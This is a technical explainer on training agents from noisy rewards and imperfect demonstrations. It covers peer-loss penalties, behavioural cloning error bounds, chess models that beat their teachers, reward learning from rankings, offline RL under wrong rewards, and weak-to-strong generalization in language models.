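Their argument for a benefit concerns the size of the constant. Relative to the true reward, the errors add

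(FP · r₊ + FN · r₋) / J

which can become large when J is small. With rewards of 0 and 1 and both error rates at 0.4, it is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, or twice the gap between a good reward and a bad one. The constant in the peer reward is an average of the two reward levels with its sign reversed, so here its size is never more than 1. A network may well find small differences between actions easier to learn when the shared constant is smaller.

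The random draw adds variance, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If the rewards are +1 and −1, good and bad ones are equally common and 40 percent are flipped, the observed reward for a given action has a variance of 0.96. The random draw adds 1, bringing the total to 1.96, but the gap in average reward between good and bad actions stays at 0.4. An agent that learns only by averaging rewards would therefore need about twice as many samples. Subtracting a running average, as in the reward-centring method of Naik and colleagues, removes the same constant with almost no added variance.

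### Why the CartPole gains are hard to explain

Wang and colleagues tested the peer reward on CartPole with 10 to 40 percent of the rewards flipped, and on Pendulum. They report substantial improvements, especially with more noise. But the surrogate reward scored higher in one CartPole setting with 30 percent of the rewards flipped.

Removing a constant bias cannot account for the CartPole gains. With rewards of +1 and −1 and equal error rates, the constant is

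FP · (+1) + FN · (−1) = 0

so the observed reward averages exactly J times the true reward. At 30 percent flips, each step the pole stays up earns 0.4 on average, and the best policy is still to keep it up.

The peer term lowers the average reward further. Every true reward in CartPole is +1, so a noisy reward drawn at random from the game's steps also averages J. The expected peer reward is then J · (1 − ξ) per step. At 30 percent flips, this is 0.32 for ξ = 0.2 and 0.2 for ξ = 0.5. At ξ = 1, the value in Lemma 1, it is zero, so on average the agent earns nothing by keeping the pole up. This is consistent with the lemma, in which the expected peer reward is J times the true reward plus a constant, here −J. But the constant is added at every step, so longer episodes accumulate more of it.

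Putting the squared error of a Q-value estimate into the general objective, instead of changing the reward, leads to a different calculation. For a weight below 1, the estimate settles where the effective reward is

(r̄ − ξ · m̃) / (1 − ξ)

with r̄ as the average observed reward for that state and action, and m̃ as the average over all of them. This widens the gap between good and bad actions. But in CartPole both averages equal J, so the effective reward is J, exactly as without the penalty.

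Something else in the method must produce the improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty breaks ties. Two-level rewards are often identical in different states, and subtracting a random draw makes them differ, which might encourage exploration early in training. In their count, ties fell from 5.6 to 0.3 percent, while correct cases rose from 54.6 to 58.0 percent and incorrect ones from 39.8 to 41.7 percent. Excluding ties, the correct share barely changed, from 57.8 to 58.2 percent. A random draw contains no information about which of two tied states is better, so any benefit would have to come from exploration. Adding random noise of the same size to the rewards should then help about as much.

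Reward scale is another possible explanation. A neural network with a fixed learning rate can learn better from rewards of one size than another. At 30 percent flips, the surrogate reward only multiplies every reward by 2.5, so its higher score in one setting suggests that scale may matter. But in CartPole, the peer reward is smaller on average than the observed reward. If bigger rewards were the whole explanation, the penalty should have lowered the score.

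Their remaining suggestion is that the penalty favours confident predictions, which earlier work on noisy labels had found helpful. This is plausible for a policy trained on log-probabilities, where the effect follows from the objective. It is less clear in Q-learning with a modified reward, because the update does not directly reward confidence. The gains may be real, but the bias argument does not explain them, and the penalty is better supported in cloning.

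### What the penalty does to a memorising clone

For demonstrations, the objective is

E[log π(ãᵢ | sᵢ)] − ξ · E[log π(ãₖ | sⱼ)]

where ã is the weak demonstrator's action. The first term is ordinary behavioural cloning. The second makes it costly to give a high probability to actions that the demonstrator took somewhere else.

Wang and colleagues give an example with four demonstrations, in which the demonstrator takes actions 1, 1, 1 and 0. They score a policy by how often its action matches the demonstrator's, minus how often it matches on randomly re-paired samples. A policy that has memorised all four demonstrations gets a score of 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375, compared with 1 without the penalty. They conclude that the method penalises full agreement.

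But training compares policies, so the memorising policy's score matters only in relation to the others. Here are three policies with a penalty weight of 1:

| Policy's actions | Matches on the demonstrations | Matches after re-pairing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Suppose the single 0 was the demonstrator's mistake. Then the right policy always takes action 1 and scores 0. The penalty has increased the memorising policy's lead over it from 0.25 to 0.375. If the third demonstration was the mistake instead, the right policy is the one in the last row, which also scores below the memorising policy.

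The same holds beyond the toy example. In any recorded state, copying the demonstrator's action scores 1 − ξp, where p is that action's overall frequency, while choosing another action scores −ξq, where q is the other action's frequency. Since p and q differ by less than 1 unless every recorded action is the same, copying always scores higher when ξ is at or below 1. A policy flexible enough to choose separately in each state therefore gets its highest score by memorising every demonstration. In the toy example, memorising stops being the best policy only when ξ exceeds 2, and the best-scoring policy then takes action 0 every time.

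The penalty removes the credit for matching overall frequencies. A policy that always takes the demonstrator's most common action gains nothing, just as the lazy workers earn nothing for always answering "safe". This is useful, but it does not stop a network from learning the demonstrator's individual mistakes.

With many demonstrations in similar states, the objective instead compares how often the demonstrator takes an action in those states with how often it takes the action overall. If a driver should brake in half of all situations, but brakes in only 40 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest, braking is a minority choice everywhere. Overall, though, the driver brakes in 25 percent of situations, so braking is more common than average where it is right. As with the cats, the penalty can recover the correct policy where a majority vote would fail.

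The logarithm also makes the method favour confident policies. Suppose two actions are right equally often and the demonstrator errs 30 percent of the time. A plain clone that samples its actions then errs equally often. With the penalty, the probabilities of the right and wrong actions are proportional to 0.7 − 0.5ξ and 0.3 − 0.5ξ, so the right action has probability 0.83 at ξ = 0.4 and 1 at ξ = 0.6. The penalty should be compared with a plain clone that always takes its most probable action, since that clone gets the same benefit without the penalty.

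### How much the cloning guarantee covers

Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues bounds the error rate of the peer clone. It has the same form as a result that Liu and Guo proved for classifiers:

error ≤ (1 + ξ) / J · √(2 log(2/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where N is the number of demonstrations. For classifiers, the error is the excess over that of the best possible one.

With N = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and ξ = 1, the square root is about 0.027. If 20 percent of the demonstrator's actions are flipped in each direction, J is 0.6 and the bound is 9 percent. If 40 percent are flipped, J is 0.2 and the bound is 27 percent, and it would take 90,000 demonstrations to bring it back to 9 percent. Both bounds are below the demonstrator's own error rate. But when flips are equally likely in both directions, the ideal value of the weight ξ for unequal classes is zero, which halves the bounds to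 4.5 and 14 percent.

The formula also has no term for the number of policies that the learner chooses from. A square-root bound of this kind applies to a single policy chosen before anyone has seen the data. When training searches through many policies, one of them may fit the sample by luck, and the bound has to allow for that. Without such a term, the bound cannot hold for every policy class. For example, a class could include a policy that reproduces all 10,000 recorded actions and takes the wrong action in every other state. This policy gets the highest possible score on the recorded sample, but if states seldom recur, it is wrong almost all the time.

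For general losses, Liu and Guo give a longer bound that contains the missing term, the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its members can fit random labels. For a large network that can memorise any labels, this term may be so big that the bound is useless. The guarantee against overfitting is therefore strong for a small class with many demonstrations, but much weaker for the over-parameterised networks that motivated the method.

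The method also assumes that the demonstrator's errors are random. If a driver brakes late only on wet roads, late braking is more common there than overall, so the objective treats it as informative and rewards the clone for copying it.

### Half-trained Atari players and paired students

To test the cloning objective, Wang and colleagues used half-trained agents as demonstrators in four Atari games. The students scored higher than their demonstrators but lower than a fully trained agent. In Freeway, the student's performance collapsed when the penalty weight was 1.0.

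Half-trained players are a hard test of the theory because their mistakes are unlikely to be independent of the state. An agent that has not yet learned some part of a game will probably misplay that part consistently, and the penalty cannot correct this. But a student that plays more decisively than its demonstrator will avoid many of the demonstrator's occasional slips, which could be enough to beat the demonstrator without reaching the level of a full-strength player.

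The objective may explain the collapse in Freeway, where the best move is nearly always to go up. At a penalty weight of 1, the objective does not reward a policy for matching the demonstrator's overall action frequencies, and the worst case for this is a game where one action is right almost everywhere. Suppose the demonstrator goes up 90 percent of the time overall and 85 percent of the time in some group of states. The objective then multiplies the log-probability of going up in those states by 0.85 − 0.90 = −0.05, so training pushes that probability towards zero, even though going up is still by far the demonstrator's most common choice there. At a weight of 0.5, the coefficient is 0.40, and going up keeps a probability of 0.8.

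A developer therefore has to choose the penalty weight carefully instead of estimating error rates, which is difficult without a trustworthy score to tune against. Wang and colleagues report that the peer reward is not sensitive to its weight, but in Freeway, whether the student could play at all depended on the weight.

Wang and colleagues also compared their method with DAgger, in which the demonstrator labels the states that the student reaches. They note that the penalty can be added to DAgger. Neither can replace the other, because DAgger changes which states the demonstrations cover, while the penalty changes how the student learns from them.

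The last application is policy co-training, in which two agents work on the same task from different descriptions of it, and each learns both from rewards and by cloning the other. Each agent's supervisor is therefore another learner, which may be no better than its student early in training. The agents could reward each other for settling on the same poor habit, like the workers who always answer "safe". Subtracting their agreement on re-paired samples removes the benefit of a habit that both follow in every state. Wang and colleagues report improvements in this setting as well. However, the penalty does not remove a mistake that the agents share only in particular states, because their agreement there is higher than chance.

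## Cloning imperfect demonstrators in games and robotics

The peer penalty changes what a clone learns about the states in the recordings. Once the clone acts on its own, a small mistake can take it to a state that no recording covers, where it is likely to make another. This problem, called compounding error, can make a clone fail even when every demonstration is perfect. A clone of a good driver, for instance, has few examples of how to steer back from the kerb, because good drivers seldom get that close to it.

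### How small errors grow with the length of the task

Suppose a clone earns 1 point for each correct step, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping at every step, and earns nothing after a slip because it never recovers. On average, it loses about 0.5 of 100 points over 100 steps and about 48 of 1,000 points over 1,000 steps. Making the task ten times as long makes the loss nearly a hundred times as large, because the clone has more chances to slip and more reward left to lose after each slip.

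Ross and Bagnell proved the general result in 2010. As Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate it, the clone's expected return falls short of the demonstrator's by at most about

R · H · ε

where H is the number of steps, R is the largest return an episode can give, and ε is how often the clone disagrees with the demonstrator in the states the demonstrator visits. If each step is worth up to 1, R equals H and the bound grows with the square of H. This is not just a pessimistic calculation, since a task with only three states can reach the bound.

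DAgger, which Ross and colleagues published in 2011, addresses this problem by having the demonstrator label the states that the clone reaches. The clone repeatedly retrains on the old and new data together, so it learns how to steer back from the kerb. The bound becomes μ · H · ε, where μ is the most that a single wrong action can lose if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a slip loses five points before the demonstrator recovers, the bound on the clone's loss in the example is about 0.05 points over 100 steps and 0.5 over 1,000. On a cliff edge, where one wrong step ends the run, μ can be as large as H and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger also needs a demonstrator who is available throughout training, and a demonstrator who drives badly near the kerb will give bad labels there.

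Foster and colleagues showed that plain cloning is often better than the quadratic bound suggests. The old argument bounds the error per step and then multiplies by the worst damage a step can do. Their analysis treats whole episodes. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and a candidate policy departs from the demonstrator somewhere in a share p of episodes. It agrees with all n recorded episodes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which soon becomes tiny, so any candidate that fits the recordings probably has a p of at most about log|Π| / n, where |Π| is the number of candidates. A departure costs at most R. The loss is therefore at most about

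R · log|Π| / n

which grows in proportion to H when each step is worth up to 1, and not at all when the total return has a fixed limit. The logarithmic loss suits this argument because the log-probabilities of an episode's actions add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence.

The result requires that one of the candidates matches the demonstrator exactly and that the same policy applies at every step. Learning a separate policy for each time step means learning H times as much, which brings back the quadratic dependence on H. That dependence can also return when the demonstrator acts at random, unless mistakes can be recovered from with little loss. Under the same conditions, Foster and colleagues proved that querying the demonstrator during training cannot improve on cloning in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the clone's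 loss did not grow with the length of the task.

All these bounds measure distance from the demonstrator, so a perfect clone of a terrible driver has zero loss. In *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, Sasaki and Yamashina (2021) separate the demonstrator's errors from those added by imperfect training. If the demonstrator slips with probability ε at each step, the clone slips with probability ε + ζ, where ζ comes from training and shrinks with more recordings. They assume that rewards after a slip may be as low as zero, so their guarantee for the clone includes the average of (1 − slip rate)ᵗ over the episode. With a slip rate of 1 percent, this average is 0.63 over 100 steps and 0.10 over 1,000.

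### Why some mistakes average out

Whether a clone can outperform its demonstrators depends on how their mistakes are distributed. In a chess position with one right move and four wrong ones, two groups of players might both find the right move 40 percent of the time, but with independent mistakes in one group and mostly mistakes from a shared habit in the other.

| | Right move | Commonest wrong move | Each other wrong move | Clone that samples its moves | Clone that plays its top choice |
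|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 40% | 15% | 15% | Right 40% of the time | Always right |
| Shared habit | 40% | 45% | 5% | Right 40% of the time | Always wrong |

With enough games, the clone learns these percentages, so choosing its most probable move amounts to taking a vote among the players. If their mistakes are independent, the wrong votes are split among four moves, and the right move wins even though most players got it wrong. But if the players share a bad habit, their wrong votes go to the same move, which wins instead, and the clone plays worse than the people it learned from.

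Mixing players with different strengths can help for the same reason. Suppose there are five equally common types of position, and each of five players knows a different type perfectly but chooses at random among ten moves in the others. Each player is right 28 percent of the time, because they play a fifth of positions perfectly and get 10 percent of the rest right. In any position, the right move gets 28 percent of the votes and each wrong move gets 8 percent, so the move with the most votes is always right.

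But suppose a fifth of the games come from masters who always find the right move, and the rest come from beginners, half of whom fall for the same trap while a tenth find the right move. The trap then makes up 40 percent of the moves and the right move 28 percent, so a clone that picks the most common move still falls into the trap every time.

### Chess students that beat their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the vote on games by real players. They took the games from Lichess, a free chess website with about a billion games from January to October 2023. They trained three networks of 50 million parameters each, one only on games by players rated up to 1000, one up to 1300 and one up to 1500. The networks learned to predict the text of the moves without a picture of the board, the rules or a reward.

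When a network like this plays, a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors its top choice. At temperature τ, the usual rule makes each move's probability proportional to p^(1/τ), where p is the probability the network learned. At τ = 1, the network plays like a randomly chosen teacher. In the first row of the table above, the right move's probability rises from 40 percent at τ = 1 to 64 percent at τ = 0.5 and more than 99.9 percent at τ = 0.1.

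Zhang and colleagues proved that, if every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position, a perfect clone at temperature τ = 1 can never outperform the best of them, because its average score is the average of theirs. Any improvement therefore has to come from lowering the temperature.

At a temperature of τ = 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 in matches against the chess engine Stockfish. The first network was therefore rated roughly 500 points above the best players it was trained on. To see where the gain came from, the experimenters analysed 100 of that network's games. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's top choice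 from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. These results are roughly what one would expect if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not beat its teachers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, moves did vary less in the 1300 dataset than in the 1000 dataset, and least in the 1500 dataset.

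That evidence is suggestive but limited. The measure covers mostly openings and endgames, because nearly every position in the middle of a game is unique. A narrow spread could also mean that players agree on the right move. The results would look much the same if a network of this size, playing without being given the board position, cannot get much beyond 1500.

### Reweighting by the clone's earlier policy

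Low temperature works when a policy chooses from a list, but a robot's actions are usually continuous, such as the force on a joint, and a common type of cloned policy predicts a bell curve for each one. Suppose the right response to an obstacle is to steer left, at −1, and the demonstrator does so 60 percent of the time but steers right, at +1, the other 40 percent. The best-fitting bell curve is centred at −0.2, so the clone drives almost straight into the obstacle, and lowering the temperature makes it do so more consistently.

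Sasaki and Yamashina fix this by training the clone several times on the same recordings. In each new round they weight every demonstrated action by the probability that the previous clone gave it:

maximise E[ π_old(a | s) · log π(a | s) ]

Actions to which the old clone gave a low probability now count for less. In the steering example, the centre of the bell curve is at −0.20 after plain cloning, then at −0.39, −0.58, −0.79 and −0.98 in the next four rounds. For choices from a list, the ideal result after m rounds is a policy proportional to pᵐ, equivalent to sampling from a plain clone at temperature 1/m.

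The full method splits the recordings into five parts, trains a network on each and averages the five policies. It does this for five rounds, so it takes 25 times as much computation as plain cloning. It needs no scores, no rewards and no trials on the robot. It depends on the assumption that the right action is where the demonstrated actions cluster most densely.

The demonstrator in these simulated robot tests was a well-trained agent that sometimes acted at random. The table gives scores from one test with 50,000 recorded steps, scaled so that the expert scores 1 and a random policy scores 0.

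| Robot | One clone | Average of five clones | Five clones with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.149 | 0.664 | 0.995 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.305 | 0.459 | 1.058 |
| Hopper | 0.258 | 0.352 | 0.573 |
| Walker2d | 0.071 | 0.279 | 0.364 |

Averaging accounts for much of the gain on Ant and Walker2d, and reweighting for most of it on the other two. Results were worse when the demonstrator's mistake was always to do nothing. A repeated mistake forms its own sharp peak, and the weights can then pull the clone towards it. Sasaki and Yamashina leave cases where the chance of a mistake depends on the state for later work, though they acknowledge that these are more common in practice.

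### Scores from people who can judge but not play

A spectator who recognises good play can keep a clone from copying a mistake that most beginners make, which a majority vote cannot do. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) ask for a confidence score r(x) for some of the recorded state-action pairs x, defined as the probability that the pair came from an optimal demonstrator. They argue that basketball fans could supply such scores without being able to play.

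By Bayes' rule, the distribution of optimal play is

p_opt(x) = r(x) · p(x) / α

where p is the distribution of all the recordings and α is the share of them that are optimal, estimated by the average score. In the example with masters and beginners, α is 0.2. The trap has 40 percent of the votes but a score of 0, so its weight is zero. The right move has 28 percent of the votes, of which 20 came from masters, so its score is 20/28. Its corrected share is (20/28) × 0.28 / 0.2 = 1.

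The experimenters scored only 20 percent of the recordings. Their first method, 2IWIL, trains a classifier to predict scores for the rest, then uses the scores to weight the recordings in GAIL, an adversarial imitation method that rewards the agent for fooling a second network. Their second method, IC-GAIL, skips the prediction. It mixes the agent's behaviour with the bad part of the demonstrations, in the proportions found in the data, and trains the agent until the mixture matches the recordings as a whole, which happens only when the agent matches the good part. Unlike cloning, both methods require the agent to practise in the environment.

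Wu and colleagues tested 2IWIL and IC-GAIL on simulated robots, with a third of the demonstrations from an optimal policy and the rest from two partly trained ones. They report that both methods beat ordinary GAIL by a wide margin, though by less on Walker2d, and that IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL but ended up performing better. In later tests by Sasaki and Yamashina, 2IWIL scored 1.04 on Ant to IC-GAIL's 0.63, and the two were close on Hopper, so which method does better seems to depend on the data.

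The scores in these experiments came from a classifier that the experimenters had trained on the demonstrations in advance, not from people. The methods still worked on Ant when the experimenters added random noise to the scores, but fans who consistently overrate flashy play would make systematic errors, and weighting would pass those on to the agent. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) removes the need for supplied scores by learning them during training. It adjusts them using an outer loss that measures how good the resulting policy is, so the developer needs a way to measure policy quality instead.

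### Ranking demonstrations to infer a reward

Weighting can recover the best behaviour in the recordings, but if every demonstrator is poor, there may be little worth recovering. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use rankings to go further. Their method, T-REX, takes recordings ordered from worst to best and trains a network r̂ to give each state a reward, so that better recordings have higher totals. For a worse recording i and a better recording j, the network's probability of ordering them correctly is

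exp(Σⱼ r̂) / (exp(Σᵢ r̂) + exp(Σⱼ r̂))

where each sum runs over the states in that recording. A lead of 2 points gives a probability of 0.88. Training maximises the logarithm of this probability over thousands of pairs of short clips, and reinforcement learning then trains an agent on r̂.

Suppose three recordings show a robot running at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, with faster runs ranked higher. A policy cloned from them would learn to run at those speeds. A reward that rises with speed fits the ranking and would score 5 metres per second higher still, though nobody demonstrated it. But a reward that peaks at 3.5 metres per second fits equally well, so the ranking does not prove that faster is always better. Whether the agent can improve on its demonstrators depends on whether the reward network happens to continue the trend correctly.

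In their simulated robot tests, Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from successive stages of an agent's training and ranked them by true return. For HalfCheetah, the smallest set contained only the nine worst demonstrations. They report that T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration and tolerated considerable noise in the rankings. It also worked when demonstrations were ranked only by the order in which an improving learner produced them.

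Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, then removed the need for human ranking. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator, runs the clone with increasing amounts of random action, and ranks the less noisy runs higher. T-REX learns a reward from this ranking. D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise makes the clone steadily worse.

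They also give a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator. The demonstrator's return has to fall short of the best possible by more than

ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ)

where ‖ε‖ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and ε_Φ measures how far the agent's behaviour is from optimal behaviour. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. If the learned reward is off by up to 0.01, the second term is 2. If it is off by up to 0.1, the term is 20. So the guarantee is easiest to meet when the demonstrator is bad and the learned reward is good.

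*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex tasks. This could happen if the clone has learned the demonstrator's habit of getting stuck at the same wall. A few random actions may free it, but D-REX would rank that better run lower because it is noisier. The paper also warns that a fixed learned reward can be wrong in states that the demonstrations never reached, and an agent trying to surpass the demonstrations has to visit such states.

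Sasaki and Yamashina's comparison gives some reason for caution. They gave T-REX recordings ranked by their share of random actions, much as D-REX would rank them, and it scored 0.59 on Ant, 0.44 on Hopper and 0.00 on HalfCheetah. Their own method scored at least 1 on all three. But they designed the test for mistakes spread randomly over many actions, which suits their method, and they may not have tuned T-REX as carefully as its inventors would have.

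### When recorded rewards make bad demonstrations useful

If the recordings also contain rewards, the developer can use offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on a fixed dataset without letting it act. Given two failed attempts, an offline learner can combine the good start of one with the good ending of the other, whereas a clone learns to repeat the failures.

The agent may overestimate actions it has never seen, because the data contain no outcomes that would correct the estimate. Offline methods therefore use pessimistic estimates. One version subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each action. The penalty shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded examples of that action, so actions with few examples have their values reduced the most.

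Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two approaches in tasks whose total return is at most 1. Their bound on a clone's loss is, leaving out logarithmic factors,

(C* − 1) · H / 2 + |S| · H / N

where |S| is the number of states, N the number of recorded steps and H the effective length of the task. C* is 1 when the data come from an optimal policy, and rises as they cover that policy's behaviour less well. More data shrinks only the second term. With C* = 1.01 and H = 100, the first term is 0.5, or half of the highest possible return. For pessimistic offline learning, every term in the bound shrinks as N grows.

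When the data are exactly optimal, neither offline learning nor cloning has an advantage in general, because neither learns how to act in states that the recordings do not cover. Offline learning can still do better with nearly optimal data if precise action matters at only a few moments. For example, a robot can approach a cup in many ways but has to grasp it carefully. An offline learner can use rewards to identify which approaches are good enough, whereas a clone uses its data to learn the demonstrator's exact path. With noisier data that cover more of the states around the optimal path, the bound on the offline learner's loss grows only with the square root of the horizon H, while the bound for a clone of an expert grows with H.

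The experiments with simulated robot arms used CQL, a pessimistic version of Q-learning. The arms learned from camera images, and the noisy data included failed attempts. The table shows success rates with equal amounts of data.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close one drawer, open another and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
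| Move an object, open a drawer and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Robots trained on the worse demonstrations performed far better. Those demonstrations included failures the agent could learn from, because the rewards marked which attempts had failed. Tuning also mattered, since untuned CQL on expert data performed about as well as cloning or worse.

With human demonstrations for a simulated robot hand, CQL's advantage over cloning mostly disappeared. Tuned CQL scored 78 percent at hammering and 79 percent at opening a door, while cloning scored 71 and 86 percent. Neither succeeded at moving a ball to a target. Kumar and colleagues note that earlier comparisons also gave conflicting results. Mandlekar and colleagues, for example, found that cloning, or cloning only the highest-scoring recordings, did better on some tasks. Keeping only the best recordings, however, leaves less training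 data and discards the good parts of failed attempts.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Offline reinforcement learning does not always depend heavily on correct rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. On several datasets, agents trained on wrong rewards beat agents trained to copy the behavior in the same data, and a few beat agents trained on the true rewards.

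Pessimism explains much of this. If every recorded reward is zero, actions differ only in the penalty for leaving the data, so the best policy is to stay among the recorded states for as long as possible. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the recordings stop when it falls, so staying in the data means staying upright. The recorded robot was also trying to move forward, so an agent that stays in the data tends to hop forward too.

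A pessimistic agent may keep hopping even when the reward is negated. Suppose hopping earns a true reward of 0.8 per step, so the agent observes −0.8, and γ is 0.99. Hopping forever is then worth −80. An agent that learned by acting would soon discover that falling stops the losses, like the CartPole agents that dropped the pole. A pessimistic agent has no data on what follows the last recorded frame, so it assumes the worst possible reward of −1 at every later step. That is worth −100, which is worse than −80, so the agent keeps hopping.

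When training with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the recorded transitions that marked a fall as the end of an episode. If they had kept those transitions, a fall would have been worth about 0, and the negated reward would probably have favoured falling.

Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately maximises the observed reward subject to staying within the data. The agent does well under the true reward if every policy that maximises the observed reward under this constraint is also good under the true one. They call this condition positive data bias. It can arise because someone stopped the bad attempts early, as in Hopper, or because the demonstrator was an expert, so staying within the data means behaving like the expert.

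The effect disappears when the data lack this bias. HalfCheetah's recordings all last 1,000 steps because falling does not end the episode. On HalfCheetah datasets other than the expert one, agents trained with wrong rewards in most cases did at best about as well as the recorded behaviour or a clone of it. On the dataset that mixed mediocre and expert runs, scores fell as the rewards departed further from the true ones. Agents with wrong rewards also did worse on Hopper and Walker2d data collected from many stages of training, which contained many ways to stay upright, some of them poor. The results depended on the algorithm too. CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on the Walker2d datasets other than the expert one, while two algorithms with provable pessimism generally did well where the data had a strong bias.

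Wide coverage can therefore help or harm, depending on the rewards. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, failed attempts helped because correct rewards marked them as failures. With wrong rewards, the same variety gives the agent more bad policies to choose from. Narrow data can be just as dangerous if the recorded behaviour goes against what the designer wants. Li and colleagues warn that even correct rewards may not produce the right policy in that case. They recommend that researchers also train their offline algorithms on wrong rewards, because a high benchmark score may be due mostly to the data rather than the reward.

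## Strong language models trained on a weaker model's labels

In the chess experiment of Zhang and colleagues, a network could outplay its teachers because it learned from many players, whose different mistakes tended to cancel out. A single weak supervisor's mistakes don't cancel out, because it makes the same mistake every time the same question comes up. The student can still do better than the supervisor if it already knows things the supervisor doesn't. Large language models know a great deal before they are trained for a particular task, because they have already learned to predict huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining.

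Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this setting at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They were concerned with future models that surpass people. If such a model writes a million lines of code, nobody can reliably judge whether the code is safe, so human supervision will contain errors. To study the problem in advance, they put a small language model in the place of the human and a large one in the place of the superhuman model. Each experiment uses three models:

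1. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model. The experimenters train it on true labels for half of a dataset, and its predictions on the other half become the weak labels.
2. The student is a large pretrained model that learns the task from the weak labels alone.
3. The ceiling is a copy of the large model that learns from true labels, to show what the student could have achieved.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

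PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0, and one that matches its ceiling has a PGR of 1. In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were networks that had learned from unlabelled images. AlexNet labelled 56.6 percent of test photos correctly, the larger student 64.2 percent and its ceiling 74.9 percent, so the PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42 percent. The smaller student was less accurate, at 60.7 percent, but had a higher PGR of 58 percent because its ceiling was only 63.7 percent.

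### What the students recovered

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Results differed sharply between tasks.

The language tasks were 22 datasets of yes-or-no questions about science, common sense, ethics and similar subjects. Even when the supervisor was very weak and the student far larger, plain training on the weak labels recovered more than 20 percent of the gap. The share recovered rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and it was often above 50 percent for the largest students.

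In the chess puzzles, the task was to find the best next move given the earlier moves of a game. PGR was above 40 percent for some supervisor-student pairs of similar size but close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and it fell as the student grew. Training on labels from much weaker supervisors left some students worse at the puzzles than the same model with no puzzle training. Burns and colleagues also trained two models of intermediate size in sequence, each of which labelled new puzzles for the next model. This bootstrapping raised PGR in chess, but it helped little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

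In reward modelling, the model predicts which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred. Students usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent, even when the two models were close in size. First training the models to predict the text of the answers, without the preferences, raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues list as an open question why the results were poor here compared with those on the language tasks.

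### Overfitting before the end of the first pass

With unlimited data, a flexible student that fits the weak labels as well as possible becomes a copy of its supervisor, and its PGR is zero. Burns and colleagues saw students move in that direction during training. In reward modelling, the accuracy of students much larger than their supervisors often rose at first on the true labels, then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. These students had seen each example at most once, so they were learning the supervisor's consistent mistakes rather than memorising individual examples.

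Stopping training at the best point raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best of many noisy test scores may exaggerate these gains slightly. Finding the best point also required true labels, which are assumed to be unavailable in this setting.

A developer with only weak labels could hold some back and stop training when the student's agreement with them peaks, but the held-back labels contain the same consistent mistakes as the training labels. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions. Early in training, the student agrees with 95 percent of the supervisor's correct labels and 40 percent of its wrong ones. Later, it agrees with 97 and 70 percent. The student's accuracy has fallen from 84.5 to 76.9 percent, but its agreement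 with the supervisor has risen from 78.5 to 88.9 percent, so a developer who watched agreement would keep training. On the language tasks, using weak labels to decide when to stop gave a PGR about 10 points lower than using true labels.

How often students agree with their supervisors is also direct evidence of imitation. If a supervisor is right 70 percent of the time, a perfect student would agree with it exactly 70 percent of the time. In many cases, the actual students agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right, so these students must have copied some errors.

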